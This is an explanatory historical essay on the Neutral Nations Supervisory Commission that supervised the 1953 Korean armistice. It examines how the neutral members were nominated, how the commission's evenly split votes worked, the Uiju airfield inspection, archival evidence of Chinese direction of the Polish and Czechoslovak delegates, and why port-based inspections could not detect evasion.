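# The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea and third-party verification between adversaries

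## The Korean armistice and the four states asked to supervise it

The Korean War stopped without a peace treaty. On 27 July 1953, after three years of fighting, the military commanders of the two sides signed the Armistice Agreement, a ceasefire that is still in force. It barred both sides from reinforcing their armies in Korea. Officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, four countries that had sent no combat troops to the war, formed the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC, or "the commission") to check that both sides complied.

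Any agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would raise the question of whether states outside a rivalry can check what the rivals have promised each other. In Korea, two armies that distrusted each other gave that job to four outside states, whose inspections lasted less than three years. Historians and former officials disagree about why the inspections ended so soon, and much of their disagreement is about what exactly the armistice required the four states to do.

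### Who signed

General Mark Clark of the United States signed the armistice for the UN Command, the US-led force that had fought for South Korea. Kim Il Sung signed for North Korea's Korean People's Army, and Peng Teh-huai signed for the Chinese People's Volunteers, the name under which China's troops fought. The North Korean and Chinese forces acted as one party, the northern side. There is no South Korean signature on the text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database as *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, ... concerning a military armistice in Korea* (1953).

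South Korea's government had tried to disrupt the agreement shortly before it was signed. On 18 June 1953 its officials arranged the escape of some 27,000 Korean prisoners who did not want to return to the North, according to the US report that Wadsworth (1953) sent to the UN in *Letter dated 7 August 1953 from the Acting United States Representative*. The northern side demanded assurances. The UN Command answered that it was signing for all forces under its command, including South Korea's, but would not use force to make the South Koreans comply. South Korea promised only that it would not obstruct the armistice. Half of the neutral inspectors would therefore work in a country whose government had accepted them grudgingly and had not signed the agreement.

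The agreement was also meant to be temporary but had no end date. Paragraph 60 recommended a political conference within three months to settle the Korean question, while paragraph 62 kept every provision in force until the two sides amended it or a political settlement replaced it. Walter Hermes, in *The Resumption of Negotiations*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the truce talks, records that by December 1951 Washington thought the armistice might be the only agreement on Korea for some time. Limits that the negotiators justified as interim measures before a conference might therefore have to last for years.

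### Why the northern side offered neutrals

The UN Command had wanted reciprocal inspection instead, in which each party inspects the other directly. American officers would have watched the railway at Sinuiju, on North Korea's border with China, while North Korean and Chinese officers watched the port of Pusan in the south. On 1 December 1951, the UN Command's delegates demanded joint teams at ports of entry and communication centres throughout Korea, with free movement along the main routes and joint photographic flights over the whole country, as Matthew Ridgway, then the UN commander, reported (Ridgway, 1951, in the telegram file *Lot 55D128*). Nam Il, the chief northern delegate, called such access interference in internal affairs and argued that a demarcation line with a military zone around it was enough.

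Ridgway also had doubts about unlimited access. According to Hermes, he had told Washington that autumn that inspection at selected ports would give his troops enough security, and that the northern side would use unlimited access to spy.

On 3 December 1951 the northern side offered a complete ban on bringing troops, weapons or ammunition into Korea. It proposed that states neutral in the war should inspect agreed ports behind the lines and report to the Military Armistice Commission, the joint body of the two warring sides. Within days it explained in writing that the Commission, in the words that Ridgway passed on, had "no right to operate behind the battle line of either side". Neutral teams could work there because they would include no enemy officers. This is third-party verification, in which people who belong to none of the parties to an agreement check that it is being kept. For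 example, a Swiss and a Polish officer might count American soldiers as they come off a ship at Pusan. Ridgway reported that Lee Sang Cho, a northern delegate, described the proposed neutral body to the UN Command's negotiators as "a referee" and said that nobody would be able to give it instructions.

The American negotiators found the offer of neutral observers odd because the northern side was also refusing any limit on rebuilding airfields, calling that an internal matter too. In January 1952 General Howard Turner asked the Chinese delegate, General Hsieh, how neutral observers behind the lines could be acceptable if airfield limits were not. Hermes writes in *The Package Proposal* that Hsieh described the neutrals as a way to stave off foreign interference. If Hsieh was sincere, the northern side favored Swedish or Polish observers chiefly because they were not American.

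The UN Command's delegates accepted neutral inspection without much faith in it. Admiral Joy, who led them, and his staff expected the northern side to evade any inspection behind its lines, so they thought neutral inspectors might serve about as well as joint ones. Washington was coming to rely on a different safeguard, a public warning by the countries that had fought for the UN Command that a new attack could bring a wider war.

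The two sides still disagreed over who would direct the neutral teams. The northern side wanted two independent bodies, while the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the teams under the Military Armistice Commission. Ridgway thought the point important enough to reject the northern version outright, because he feared that an independent body would bring political quarrels into a military truce. The final text was closer to the northern version. Inspection teams took direction from the NNSC "only", and the Military Armistice Commission could request inspections but not run them. The division of territory also followed a northern proposal. That proposal, dated 24 December 1951 and included in the U.S. State Department's *Lot 55D128*, assigned joint teams to the demilitarized zone and neutral inspectors to the area outside it.

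### Who counted as neutral

Paragraph 37 defined neutral nations as "those nations whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". A state could therefore qualify even if it was allied with one side, shared its ideology or wanted it to win. Poland and Czechoslovakia were communist states in the Soviet bloc, but they qualified because they had sent no combat troops. The narrow wording also helped the other pair, because a stricter definition might have excluded Sweden, which had sent a hospital unit to assist the UN Command.

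No one at the talks thought this arrangement was impartial. Washington had decided in December 1951 that it saw no real difference among the Soviet satellites and would accept any three of them, but not the Soviet Union itself. The UN Command nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway on 1 February 1952, and about two weeks later the northern side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command immediately accepted Poland and Czechoslovakia. It then offered to drop Norway if the northern side would drop the Soviet Union, but the northern side refused.

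The Americans next proposed that each side choose inspectors from any country it liked, whatever that country had done in the war, so that Americans and Russians could both serve openly as partisans. As Hermes makes clear, Washington had objected more to calling the Soviet Union neutral than to having Russian inspectors. The northern side showed no interest. On 28 April 1952 the UN Command offered a package that included a commission of just four states and dropped its demand on airfields. The northern side accepted both points but rejected the third, on prisoners of war, and that dispute kept the war going for another fifteen months.

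All four states were thus party-nominated members, each picked by one of the supervised sides. The Swiss government saw this difficulty before it sent anyone. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, quotes the foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, telling his colleagues in August 1952 that the Swiss were the neutrals of the United States and the UN, and so of a warring party. Switzerland made it a condition of joining that the others respect it as an impartial member. It still joined, partly because being useful abroad was central to how it justified its neutrality. It was the last of the four to decide, on 13 June 1953.

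### What the commission had to check

The NNSC supervised compliance with paragraph 13(c), which barred each side from bringing reinforcing troops into Korea but let it rotate them, man for man, up to 35,000 arrivals in any calendar month. A side's total arrivals since the armistice took effect could also never exceed its total departures, so a side that had sent home 20,000 men could admit only 20,000, even though the monthly cap would have allowed 35,000. Each side had to report its arrivals and departures daily, with places and numbers, to both the NNSC and the Military Armistice Commission.

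Paragraph 13(d) covered combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. A side could replace whatever was destroyed, damaged, worn out or used up, "piece-for-piece of the same effectiveness and the same type". It had to report every incoming shipment and state what had become of the items it was replacing.

Both rules worked through geography. Rotating troops and replacement weapons could enter only at ten named ports, where the commission's teams would inspect them:

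| Southern ports | Northern ports |
|---|---|
| Inchon | Sinuiju |
| Taegu | Chongjin |
| Pusan | Hungnam |
| Kangnung | Manpo |
| Kunsan | Sinanju |

The two sides reached these figures by bargaining. The UN Command first proposed rotating 75,000 men a month, with ten ports in the south and twelve in the north. The northern side first offered 5,000 men, and later no more than three ports a side. By February 1952 they had agreed on 35,000 men and were one port apart. The UN Command then agreed to five ports if the northern side would give up detailed inspection of equipment, which Ridgway feared would expose American technology. The northern side accepted at once. Paragraph 42(c) therefore let inspectors look closely enough to make sure that no reinforcing weapons were coming in, but gave them no right to examine "secret designs or characteristics". An inspector may not always be able to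 tell whether a replacement aircraft is as effective as the old one without looking at its characteristics.

The rules had other gaps. They applied only to what entered Korea, so each side was free to recruit and train Koreans already there. Hsieh pointed out during the talks that the UN Command was expanding the South Korean army. Hermes concedes that Hsieh had a point, but adds that the northern side was doing the same with North Korea's. No paragraph required either side to declare how many aircraft or guns it had in Korea on the day of signing, so the inspectors had no agreed starting figure for judging later shipments.

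The NNSC could also inspect places away from the ports. Paragraph 28 let the Military Armistice Commission, or the senior member of either side acting alone, request a special inspection anywhere outside the demilitarized zone where a violation had been reported. Arms-control specialists would now call this a challenge inspection, one that a party requests because it suspects a violation at a particular place. Paragraph 42(f) required the NNSC to investigate "without delay". In practice, its teams saw less than these terms intended, both at the ports and on special inspections.

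### From the inspection team to the commanders

The commission had four members, one senior officer from each state, and its headquarters were near Panmunjom in the demilitarized zone. Twenty inspection teams worked for it, ten fixed at the ports and ten mobile teams in reserve near the headquarters. Each team had at least four officers, half from Sweden and Switzerland and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia. A team could split into pairs, but each pair had to contain one officer from each half.

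Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC and the First Turbulent Years*, puts the delegations at 75 people for Sweden, 96 for Switzerland and 300 each for Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted to run their own supplies and communications, whereas the Swedes and Swiss relied on the warring sides for theirs. The commission was set up in a hurry. On the day the armistice was signed, the head of the Swiss delegation was still in Tokyo and had not yet made contact with the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations, and work on living quarters had not begun for any of the four. The commission nevertheless held its first meeting on 1 August 1953.

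Each team was to report as a whole to the NNSC. Individual officers could also write reports, but these counted as "informational only". The NNSC was to send copies of team reports to the Military Armistice Commission without delay, followed by its own evaluation. The Military Armistice Commission was then to send everything to the commanders of the two sides.

The armistice made the neutrals responsible for fact-finding, which meant establishing what had happened. A team at Inchon might, for instance, count twelve fighter aircraft coming off a ship. Adjudication, which meant ruling on whether the agreement had been broken, stayed with the belligerents. In this example, they would decide whether the twelve aircraft were new strength or replacements for worn-out ones. They did this through the Military Armistice Commission, which determined whether a violation had taken place and tried to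 settle it by negotiation. Each commander was responsible for punishing offenders within his own ranks.

The separation was incomplete. To evaluate a report on those aircraft, the NNSC would have to take some view on whether they matched the ones they replaced, which is most of the legal question. Paragraph 47 also barred the Military Armistice Commission from taking final action on a team's report until it had the NNSC's evaluation. If the four neutral states could not agree on an evaluation, they could delay action by the belligerents too.

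### How the commission was to decide

The armistice contains no voting rule for the NNSC. Paragraph 37 comes closest, letting the commission act whenever equal numbers of members were present from each side's nominees. This attendance rule prevented either pair from meeting without the other, but it left open whether a decision needed two, three or four votes. Paragraph 42(b) allowed the commission to adopt its own rules of procedure, but no paragraph gave it a chairman, a casting vote or an outside arbiter. Jonsson notes that the presidency later rotated. With two members from each side's nominees, a majority always required at least one member to vote with the other pair, and in practice the members mostly split by pair.

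Every body between the ports and the commanders had an even number of members. The teams were divided evenly between the two pairs of states. The Military Armistice Commission had ten officers, five from each side, and the armistice expressly required it to work without a chairman.

The negotiators did write a tie-break into an annex of the same agreement. The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, which took custody of prisoners who refused to go home, had the same four states as members, plus India. It decided by majority vote, with India's representative as chairman and umpire, and could interpret its own terms of reference. Nam Il and the UN Command's senior delegate, William Harrison, signed those terms on 8 June 1953, seven weeks before the armistice.

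The negotiating record doesn't clearly show why the supervisory commission got no fifth member, but timing probably explains part of it. By March 1952 the two sides had nearly finished the supervision clauses, and the search for neutrals had become a dispute over including the Soviet Union, with each side matching the other's list name for name. India came in a year later, as a member of the Repatriation Commission, which had a narrower job. It had to settle what happened to a known group of prisoners within a few months and then dissolve. Giving an outsider the deciding vote on that was less risky than letting one decide, for as long as the armistice lasted, whether one's own army was violating it.

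## The view that the commission failed because each side chose half its members

Several critics say the commission failed because each side chose half its members. They argue that Poland and Czechoslovakia always voted with the northern side, and that the commission could never find against that side because nobody could break a tie.

General Lacey, the senior American on the Military Armistice Commission, made this charge for the UN Command on 15 April 1954, eight months after the inspection teams started work. He wrote to the NNSC that it "has been paralyzed" and blamed the Czechoslovak and Polish members, who he said had endorsed the northern side's views before anyone had properly investigated the UN Command's complaints. On 4 May the Swedish and Swiss members wrote of the "non-cooperation" of their colleagues and doubted that the commission could work as the signatories had probably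 intended. Tomáš Smetánka, a Czech diplomat and former ambassador to South Korea, quotes both letters in his chapter of Hays and Polišenská's *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (2018).

Jonsson (2009), in *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula*, quotes two later critics. The American scholar Fred Iklé wrote in 1999 that the commission was not neutral, because two communist states held half the votes, and not supervisory, because the North Koreans could block access to anything that mattered. Iklé thought the Americans found it "worse than useless" because it could not stop the northern side from rearming but held back the American response. James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command's delegation on the Military Armistice Commission, wrote that the NNSC had "never been a truly neutral body" and had no referee.

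Iklé also thought the Americans had placed great hopes in the commission. The record of the talks suggests otherwise, but his point about the votes doesn't depend on that.

Iklé's objection and Lee's are stronger together. A partisan member does limited harm if the others can outvote him, and a body without a referee can still work if its members follow the evidence. The commission had partisan members and no way to outvote them. On this view, better evidence would not have helped, because two of the four members would have voted against any finding that embarrassed the northern side.

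For decades, critics could only infer from the behavior of the Polish and Czechoslovak members that they took direction from the Communist side. Smetánka then found minutes of their private meetings with Chinese and North Korean officers in the archive of the Czech foreign ministry. He concluded that both delegations had been "under the Chinese command". His main example is an inspection that the Swedish and Swiss officers also described.

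### The inspection at Uiju

Soon after the armistice, the UN Command received intelligence that North Korea had secretly brought in crated jet fighters from China. On 12 October 1953 it asked the commission to send a mobile team to the airfield at Uiju, just south of the Yalu River on the Chinese border. If the intelligence was right, the northern side had broken the limits on new aircraft in paragraph 13(d) of the armistice.

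Jonsson recounts that the Czechoslovak and Polish members asked how anyone could have transported fighters that way and refused to send a team. They argued that the side under suspicion could turn a mobile team away, although paragraph 28 let either side's senior member request one. They also said the request contained a formal mistake, but a check of the original wording disproved this. The commission met several times before the team set out. The team of eight men and some assistants reached Uiju on the afternoon of 14 October according to the Czechoslovak minutes, or on 15 October according to Jonsson.

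At the airfield, the Swedish and Swiss officers wanted to inspect the whole site and work out whether its aircraft had been there since the war or had arrived later. The Polish and Czechoslovak officers asked only to see the containers in the airfield's buildings. The commander assured the team that no aircraft or parts had come in after 27 July, and the team then drove around the field for 25 minutes.

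On the drive the Swedes and Swiss saw camouflaged jets and propeller aircraft. When they asked to look more closely, the northern officers told them the aircraft were military secrets. They also asked for the flight log, which could have shown when each aircraft had arrived, and were told it was secret too. The northern side also kept them away from the southern part of the field, behind a hill.

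After five days of argument, the team went over the whole airfield on 21 October and found nothing. It still could not examine the aircraft, the log or any containers. On 28 October it returned to Panmunjom without knowing where the aircraft had come from.

The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report stating that the fighters had been at Uiju during the war. The Swedish and Swiss members refused, because only the log could have cleared the northern side. Their colleagues replied that the log was irrelevant because the UN Command had complained about containers. The commission sent no report to the Military Armistice Commission.

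The northern side had some basis for keeping inspectors at a distance from the aircraft, since paragraph 42(c) protected secret designs. Its case for withholding the log was weaker, because inspectors could have read the arrival dates without learning how a MiG was built. The inspectors needed those dates because they had no declared starting count of aircraft.

The Uiju case supports the critics only in part. The northern side withheld the log, and no vote in Panmunjom could have made it hand the log over. With a majority, however, the commission could have sent the team sooner and formally reported the refusal, which the tie kept off the official record.

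Between 29 November 1953 and 12 February 1954, the Czechoslovak and Polish members blocked requests for mobile inspections in North Korea six times. On 12 February the northern side announced that it would allow no more investigations based on "defamatory accusations". Five days later Paul Mohn, the Swedish member, asked whether a side now had to admit a violation before a team could investigate it. If so, Mohn said, both sides could scrap paragraph 28. Lee counts ten mobile inspections in North Korea up to May 1956 and writes that none produced an agreed result.

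### What the Czech minutes show

On 12 October, the day the UN Command made its request, the Czechoslovak and Polish delegates met a Chinese officer whose name the minutes give as Bi Ti Lun. Bi wanted to look over the situation at Uiju before any inspectors saw it. "We need to gain time," Bi told them. Bi wanted them to use the next day's commission session to deny that an inspection was needed and to delay the team's departure, but warned them not to stall so openly that the other side could complain. The procedural objections that the Swedish and Swiss members had to answer fit this plan closely, although they delayed the team by only about two days.

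On 19 October, while the team was still arguing at Uiju, the Czechoslovak delegate told Bi that the northern side had wasted its chance. More than 46 hours had passed between the request and the team's arrival, which the delegate said was enough time to "empty the whole place" and leave only bombed-out planes and a few people to show the inspectors round. Bi thanked the delegate for the criticism and called the incident a good lesson.

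These minutes show that a delegate whose job was to find out what was on the airfield was advising the inspected side on how to hide it. They don't prove that the UN Command's intelligence was right. The northern side was entitled to keep its wartime aircraft at Uiju, and it may have wanted to hide even those from an enemy. The team found nothing on a tour two days after the Czechoslovak complaint, but the minutes that Smetánka quotes do not show whether anyone had moved aircraft in the meantime.

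Smetánka found records of some fifty such meetings, held between September 1953 and June 1954. He estimates that there were about a hundred from August 1953, or roughly two a week. Typically a Chinese officer explained the situation, gave the view of the Chinese command and told the delegates what line to take at the next session of the commission. The delegates might then ask a question or two. General František Bureš, who headed the Czechoslovak delegation, even asked how members of its inspection team in the south should handle invitations to social events. He was told that the Czechoslovaks and Poles must accept or refuse each invitation together.

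The participants knew how damaging the minutes would be and classified all of them as secret or top secret. In late 1953 a Czechoslovak officer who had taken part in the Uiju inspection attempted suicide after distressing news from home, and an American medical unit treated him. According to a delegation report of 1 December, the Chinese feared he would talk. They recommended moving him even if he might not survive, or silencing him "by other means".

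The evidence is limited. About half the records are missing, and those that survive come from one ministry in one of the four countries. Polish conduct appears only as Czechoslovak note-takers described it, and Smetánka chose which passages to quote. The commission also met more often than the coordinators, reaching its 105th session by 17 February 1954, so a Chinese officer may not have prepared the delegates for every vote.

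Even so, the missing minutes would have to be very different from the surviving ones to overturn his conclusion. Prokop Tomek, who has written a history of the Czechoslovak delegation, reaches a similar conclusion in the same volume. He writes that both delegations were in daily contact with the Chinese and North Korean armies, and that Czechoslovakia's main goal was to protect its allies' interests.

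The minutes also confirm Swiss officials' suspicion that the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations coordinated. According to Zala and colleagues' introduction to the Swiss documents, the Swiss delegation found the pair's tactics rigid and always agreed in advance.

### Zhou Enlai changes the instructions

In the winter of 1954 the Chinese officers saw the commission as a weapon, and participants at a meeting on 1 March spoke of turning it into "a fighting instrument against the enemy". This policy soon threatened the commission's survival. In mid-April Sweden and Switzerland told Beijing and Washington that they would have to reconsider taking part. On 22 April a Chinese officer relayed new instructions to the Czechoslovaks and Poles not to obstruct inspections or give the Swedes and Swiss any pretext for complaint. The aim had changed little, however. On 1 June the Chinese officer in charge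 still described the Americans as the main target and proposed to attack the Swedes and Swiss "from the flank".

Premier Zhou Enlai then took over the matter and, on 26 and 27 August 1954, held a conference in Beijing for the generals who normally met at Panmunjom. Zhou thought the truce could survive without the commission, but he told the generals to do their utmost to preserve the commission so that the Americans would be blamed if it collapsed. He also told them to keep it busy so that nobody could call it useless, to make life in the north more pleasant for the Swedes and Swiss, whom he thought bored, and to be friendlier to the Americans. General Hečko, the new Czechoslovak member, complained to a Chinese deputy foreign minister that friendship had made his delegation uncritical of everything its Chinese and Korean allies did.

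On 22 September, less than four weeks later, the commission submitted its first joint monthly report to the Military Armistice Commission. The supervisory commission had the same four members as before and still had no referee, and the main change was in what Beijing wanted from two of them.

This sequence supports Smetánka's claim that the Czechoslovaks and Poles followed the Chinese line. It also counts against the idea that an evenly split membership made all joint work impossible. But the new cooperation was shallow, because by then the commission worked mainly from figures that each side supplied about itself, so the members could sign a joint report without accusing anyone. Zhou had asked the Czechoslovaks and Poles to be busier and more polite, and nothing in Smetánka's account of the conference suggests that Zhou wanted them to start finding violations in the north.

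### Whether the Swiss and Swedes did the same for the Americans

Alex Švamberk, co-author of a Czech book on Czechoslovaks in the Korean War, accepts that Poland and Czechoslovakia mainly defended the northern side's interests, but says the Swiss and Swedes in many respects did the same for the Americans. If so, the commission's trouble was simply that both sides had sent advocates. Smetánka replies that the Czech documents show this was "definitely not the case".

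Those documents can't settle the question, because they record what Chinese officers told the Czechoslovaks and Poles, and the dispute is about dealings between the Americans and the Swiss and Swedes. Swiss and Swedish records are a better source, and they contain evidence for both men's positions.

Švamberk's best support comes from Swiss officials. The first head of the Swiss delegation, Friedrich Rihner, admitted in his final report that he had not always been able to be truly neutral. Because the northern pair voted as a bloc, the Swiss felt they constantly had to side with Sweden to keep the balance. If Switzerland abstained, the northern pair always won by two votes to one. In October 1954 a senior Swiss foreign ministry official, Zehnder, told a Canadian diplomat that this obliged Switzerland to oppose the northern pair. He disliked this because it made Switzerland look like one party's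 advocate.

The Swiss and Swedes also blocked a northern request. In November 1956 northern aircraft shot down one of two South Korean fighters that had crossed the demarcation line, and the northern side asked for a mobile team to establish that the plane had been armed. Poland and Czechoslovakia supported the request, Sweden and Switzerland opposed it, and the commission told both sides that it could not agree. This looks like the Polish and Czechoslovak refusals of 1953–54 in reverse, except that the UN Command had already suspended inspections in the south. Jonsson interprets the request as a test of whether the southern side would let inspections restart.

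A similar dispute arose in 1957, after the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe paragraph 13(d). The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted the commission to condemn this, but the Swedes and Swiss answered that the question was outside its mandate. According to Jonsson's 2006 article, the head of the Swedish delegation, Colonel Tore Wigforss, thought this stand probably helped explain why South Korean officers had come to value the commission. The Swedes and Swiss may have been right about the mandate, but their answer also suited the UN Command, which had nominated them.

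But in the commission's first months, the Swiss and Swedish members helped to inspect the side that had nominated them more closely than they had to. The Czechoslovak and Polish members demanded wider inspections in the south, some of which went beyond what the armistice required. The Swiss government reported in 1955 that its delegates and the Swedes had agreed to these for the sake of an objective and thorough check. The report is weak evidence alone, because the government was praising its own officers, but the Czech minutes support it. They record that the Polish delegate concluded at a secret meeting in February 1954 that the teams had been too eager in the south, because the other side could now demand the same in the north.

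Individual Swedes also found things the Americans would rather have kept quiet. In September 1953 a Swedish member walking around Pusan harbour noticed many crates, which turned out to hold 106 unreported grenade throwers. Two months later Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, noted that the UN Command was notoriously careless about reporting its weapons shipments.

The Swiss also resisted their nominator over whether to end the commission. The United States would have welcomed its end in the summer of 1954, and the Swiss had their own reasons to leave, including the cost, but they stayed because withdrawing would have looked like a favour to Washington. In March 1955 the Swiss observer at the UN reported that the Americans were again trying to get Switzerland and Sweden to take the blame for dissolving the commission. Zala and colleagues describe American pressure of this kind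 at length, but nothing like Bi's instructions on what to say at the next day's session.

Jonsson considers it virtually impossible, at present, to prove whether the Swedes and Swiss were objective. That seems right about any single vote but too cautious about Švamberk's comparison. The Swedes and Swiss, like the Poles and Czechoslovaks, often ended up on the side of the army that had nominated them. But there is evidence that the army told its nominees how to vote only in the case of the Poles and Czechoslovaks, and only the Swedes and Swiss are known to have defied their nominating army on something important.

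### What two votes against two can decide

If each pair of members always votes with the side that nominated it, a proposal that both sides want passes four to none, and a proposal that only one side wants fails on a two-to-two tie. The commission can then approve only what the two sides would have agreed to by bargaining directly.

The effect of a tie depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. If the members split over sending a mobile team, no team goes. If they split over whether a violation took place, there is no joint finding. Both outcomes help the accused side. Delay helped it too, since the Military Armistice Commission had to wait for the NNSC's evaluation. But a tie can also hurt the accused side. When the Swedes and Swiss refused to certify that the fighters at Uiju dated from the war, the northern side avoided a finding against it but was not cleared.

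In principle this protects both sides equally, but in practice it helped the northern side more, at least until the southern side tightened its own rules in 1954. Polish and Czechoslovak officers at the southern ports could see a lot without winning any vote. They received copies of shipping documents, and Mohn saw Polish officers photograph warships at Pusan without interference. The UN Command had no comparable view of northern territory, so it lost more whenever a tie stopped a mobile team from going north.

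The imbalance is worse if only one pair is loyal to its nominator. Suppose that the Poles and Czechoslovaks always vote for the northern side, while the Swedes and Swiss vote according to the evidence and have enough of it to judge:

| | Charge against the southern side | Charge against the northern side |
|---|---|---|
| The charge is true | Violation found, 4–0 | No finding, 2–2 |
| The charge is false | No finding, 2–2 | Charge rejected, 4–0 |

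The commission would then condemn the southern side whenever it was guilty but never clear it, and clear the northern side whenever it was innocent but never condemn it. The Swiss foreign ministry foresaw much of this almost a year before the armistice. On 22 August 1952 it warned the government that the Poles and Czechoslovaks would not want to find violations by the Chinese or North Koreans, so only the UN forces would be publicly condemned.

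Two disputes of 1953 fit the lower left of the table, if the Swedes and Swiss judged them correctly. In August the northern side complained that the UN Command had obstructed Red Cross teams in its prisoner-of-war camps. The UN Command agreed to an investigation, and three mobile teams left the same day. The Poles and Czechoslovaks found the complaints justified but the Swedes and Swiss did not, so the commission forwarded two separate reports. The commission also split over the grenade throwers at Pusan. An investigation showed that they had arrived before the armistice, but the Polish and Czechoslovak members disagreed, so the UN Command never got a joint report clearing it.

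The case in the upper left of the table worried Washington. Zala and colleagues explain that the Americans were considering reinforcing their own forces in Korea, which the commission would have had to record as a violation. This was one reason they wanted the commission dissolved.

To an outsider who knew how the members voted, a tie would suggest that the northern side was guilty, because the Swedes and Swiss would have voted to clear it if they could see it was innocent. This inference fails when the inspectors have seen too little. At Uiju, the Swedes and Swiss withheld their approval because nobody would show them the log, and they would have done so whether the fighters were old or new.

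The commission did sometimes agree, most notably as its inspections were ending. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the south. On 4 June the northern side endorsed an earlier Swedish proposal to withdraw the teams temporarily. The next day all four members signed a letter to the Military Armistice Commission agreeing to a provisional withdrawal. They added that the commission's legal status would not change, and that a one-sided ultimatum "should only be accepted in case of extreme need". The Swedes and Swiss were joining in a mild rebuke of the UN Command, which had nominated them, and Švamberk's comparison would not lead one to expect that.

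The letter was possible because the UN Command would be rid of the inspectors, the northern side would keep the commission in existence, and no member had to say who had broken the armistice. The Military Armistice Commission, itself evenly split, then failed to agree on a reply because the northern delegates insisted on a promise that the teams could return and the UN Command would not give one.

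## The view that the commission failed because its inspectors saw too little

Several Swedish and Swiss officers who served on the commission left accounts suggesting that its main trouble was how little its inspectors saw. The teams watched a few places at times the host knew in advance, and compared what they saw with a list the host had written. Adding a fifth member with a casting vote would not have shown them what was in the trains they missed. If the officers are right, four perfectly impartial states would have learned little more than Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia did.

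Sven Grafström, who headed the Swedish delegation in 1953, thought the commission could not stop either side from bringing in weapons. Jonsson's 2006 article quotes his estimate that effective control would need "at least one hundred or so inspection sites on both sides" instead of five. Each side had five ports, so he presumably meant a hundred on each. The number was a practitioner's guess, and Jonsson does not explain how Grafström arrived at it. The four states did not send enough people to staff such a system. Every team needed at least two officers from Sweden or Switzerland, so 200 sites would have required at least 400, but the two delegations together had only 171 people.

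### Inspecting a northern railway station

The unarmed teams began work in the second half of August 1953. Karl Axel Schön, a Swedish officer at the northern port of Chongjin, later wrote a memoir that Jonsson draws on. When Schön and some Swedish and Swiss colleagues set out on foot for the harbour, their orderlies made them turn back after a couple of hundred yards. The Czechoslovak and Polish members complained at the next meeting that the walk had violated the armistice. After that, anyone planning a long walk had to tell the liaison officers first.

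To inspect something, Schön's team told a North Korean aide, who told a liaison officer, who arranged jeeps. An armed aide or soldier rode in every vehicle. Olof Lidin, another Swede on the commission, recalled that its members in the north called themselves "supervised supervisors". On the first inspection, on 20 August, the escorts kept the team from finding out whether the airport had a usable landing strip, and the officers gave the railway station only a quick look. Their report to Panmunjom read "Nothing to report", as did the reports on later inspections of the station.

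Mines blocked the northern harbours during the commission's first months, and hardly any aircraft landed except those carrying the inspectors. Heavy goods therefore had to come mainly by rail from China. The busiest inspected crossing seems to have been Manpo, on the Yalu River, where a Swiss and Polish team worked. Urs Mueller-Lhotska, a Swiss colonel who co-wrote a history of the Swiss mission, describes the routine there. The team had to announce an inspection two hours ahead. It could not see original transport documents, so it checked the trains against what the North Koreans had told it to expect. It checked about four trains a week, and they always matched the declarations exactly.

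Colonel Paul Wakker, who led the Swiss delegation in 1953–54, gave a similar account in his final report. Stations were usually empty by the time the inspectors arrived. If a train was there and the Swiss or Swedes asked to look inside, the Czechoslovaks and Poles refused because the stationmaster had said it carried no military equipment. Wakker wrote that the teams could hear heavy rail traffic before and after these visits.

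Grafström saw a northern inspection on 12 November 1953, at Sinuiju on the Chinese border. About thirty people went along, including interpreters and liaison officers. They found many boxes of apples at one station and scrap metal at another. Grafström asked twice to cross the bridge over the Yalu as a tourist, and both times was told that there was a border there.

The head of the Swiss delegation in 1956 described teams still inspecting trains in the north that year, so Zala and colleagues can't be quite right that North Korea allowed no more investigations at the ports after February 1954. The northern side's announcement that month concerned special investigations of alleged violations, which Zala and colleagues have probably confused with inspections at the ports.

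The officers also noticed ways around the inspected stations. At Manpo, trains from China crossed a bridge into the inspectors' area, left it and went through a circular tunnel before reaching the station where the team waited. Paul Mohn, the Swedish member, pointed out that the northern side could unload trains in the tunnel. Schön counted three bridges into China near Manpo, including a railway bridge outside the inspectors' area. In March 1955 the American magazine *Time* reported that the northern side had built a new spur line two miles from the checkpoint at Sinuiju and was using it to bring in illegal arms.

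None of the officers Jonsson cites saw a weapon come in by these routes. Mohn and Schön described opportunities to bring weapons in, and *Time* reported an accusation. The closest thing to a sighting was at Chongjin, where Swedish officers occasionally saw large boxes of Czech or East German origin on the railway. They never learned what was inside because the Czechoslovak and Polish members refused to inspect the station, saying it was not near the border.

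### Why harder checking could not help

Suppose that a side brings in *n* illicit shipments. Let *f* be the share of them that passes through an inspected port, and let *p* be the chance that inspectors check a shipment there and recognise it for what it is. The inspectors then catch any one shipment with probability *fp* and miss it with probability 1 − *fp*. If the shipments are independent of each other, the inspectors miss all of them with probability (1 − *fp*)ⁿ. Their chance of catching at least one is therefore

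1 − (1 − *fp*)ⁿ

For 20 illicit shipments, the formula gives these chances:

| Share of shipments passing an inspected port | Inspectors check one in ten | Inspectors check half | Inspectors check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (*f* = 0.5) | 64% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| One in twenty (*f* = 0.05) | 10% | 40% | 64% |
| None (*f* = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If half the shipments pass through the ports, inspectors who check only one in ten of those will probably find something. If only one in twenty passes through, inspectors have to check every one that does to have the same chance. If none does, *fp* is zero, and inspectors can't find anything however hard they work.

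The smuggling side also chooses *f*. The armistice named the ports, so each side knew where the inspectors were and could send anything illicit another way. Stricter checks would have given it more reason to do so. Two hours' notice also let the northern side clear the station of any train it did not want the team to see, which lowered *p*. The tunnel at Manpo may have made the effective value of *f* zero even for trains that stopped at the inspected station, because cargo could be unloaded before they arrived.

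If illicit cargo never reached the platform, the teams at Manpo would have found that every train matched its declaration whether or not the northern side was cheating. Their perfect results are therefore not evidence for or against the northern side's compliance.

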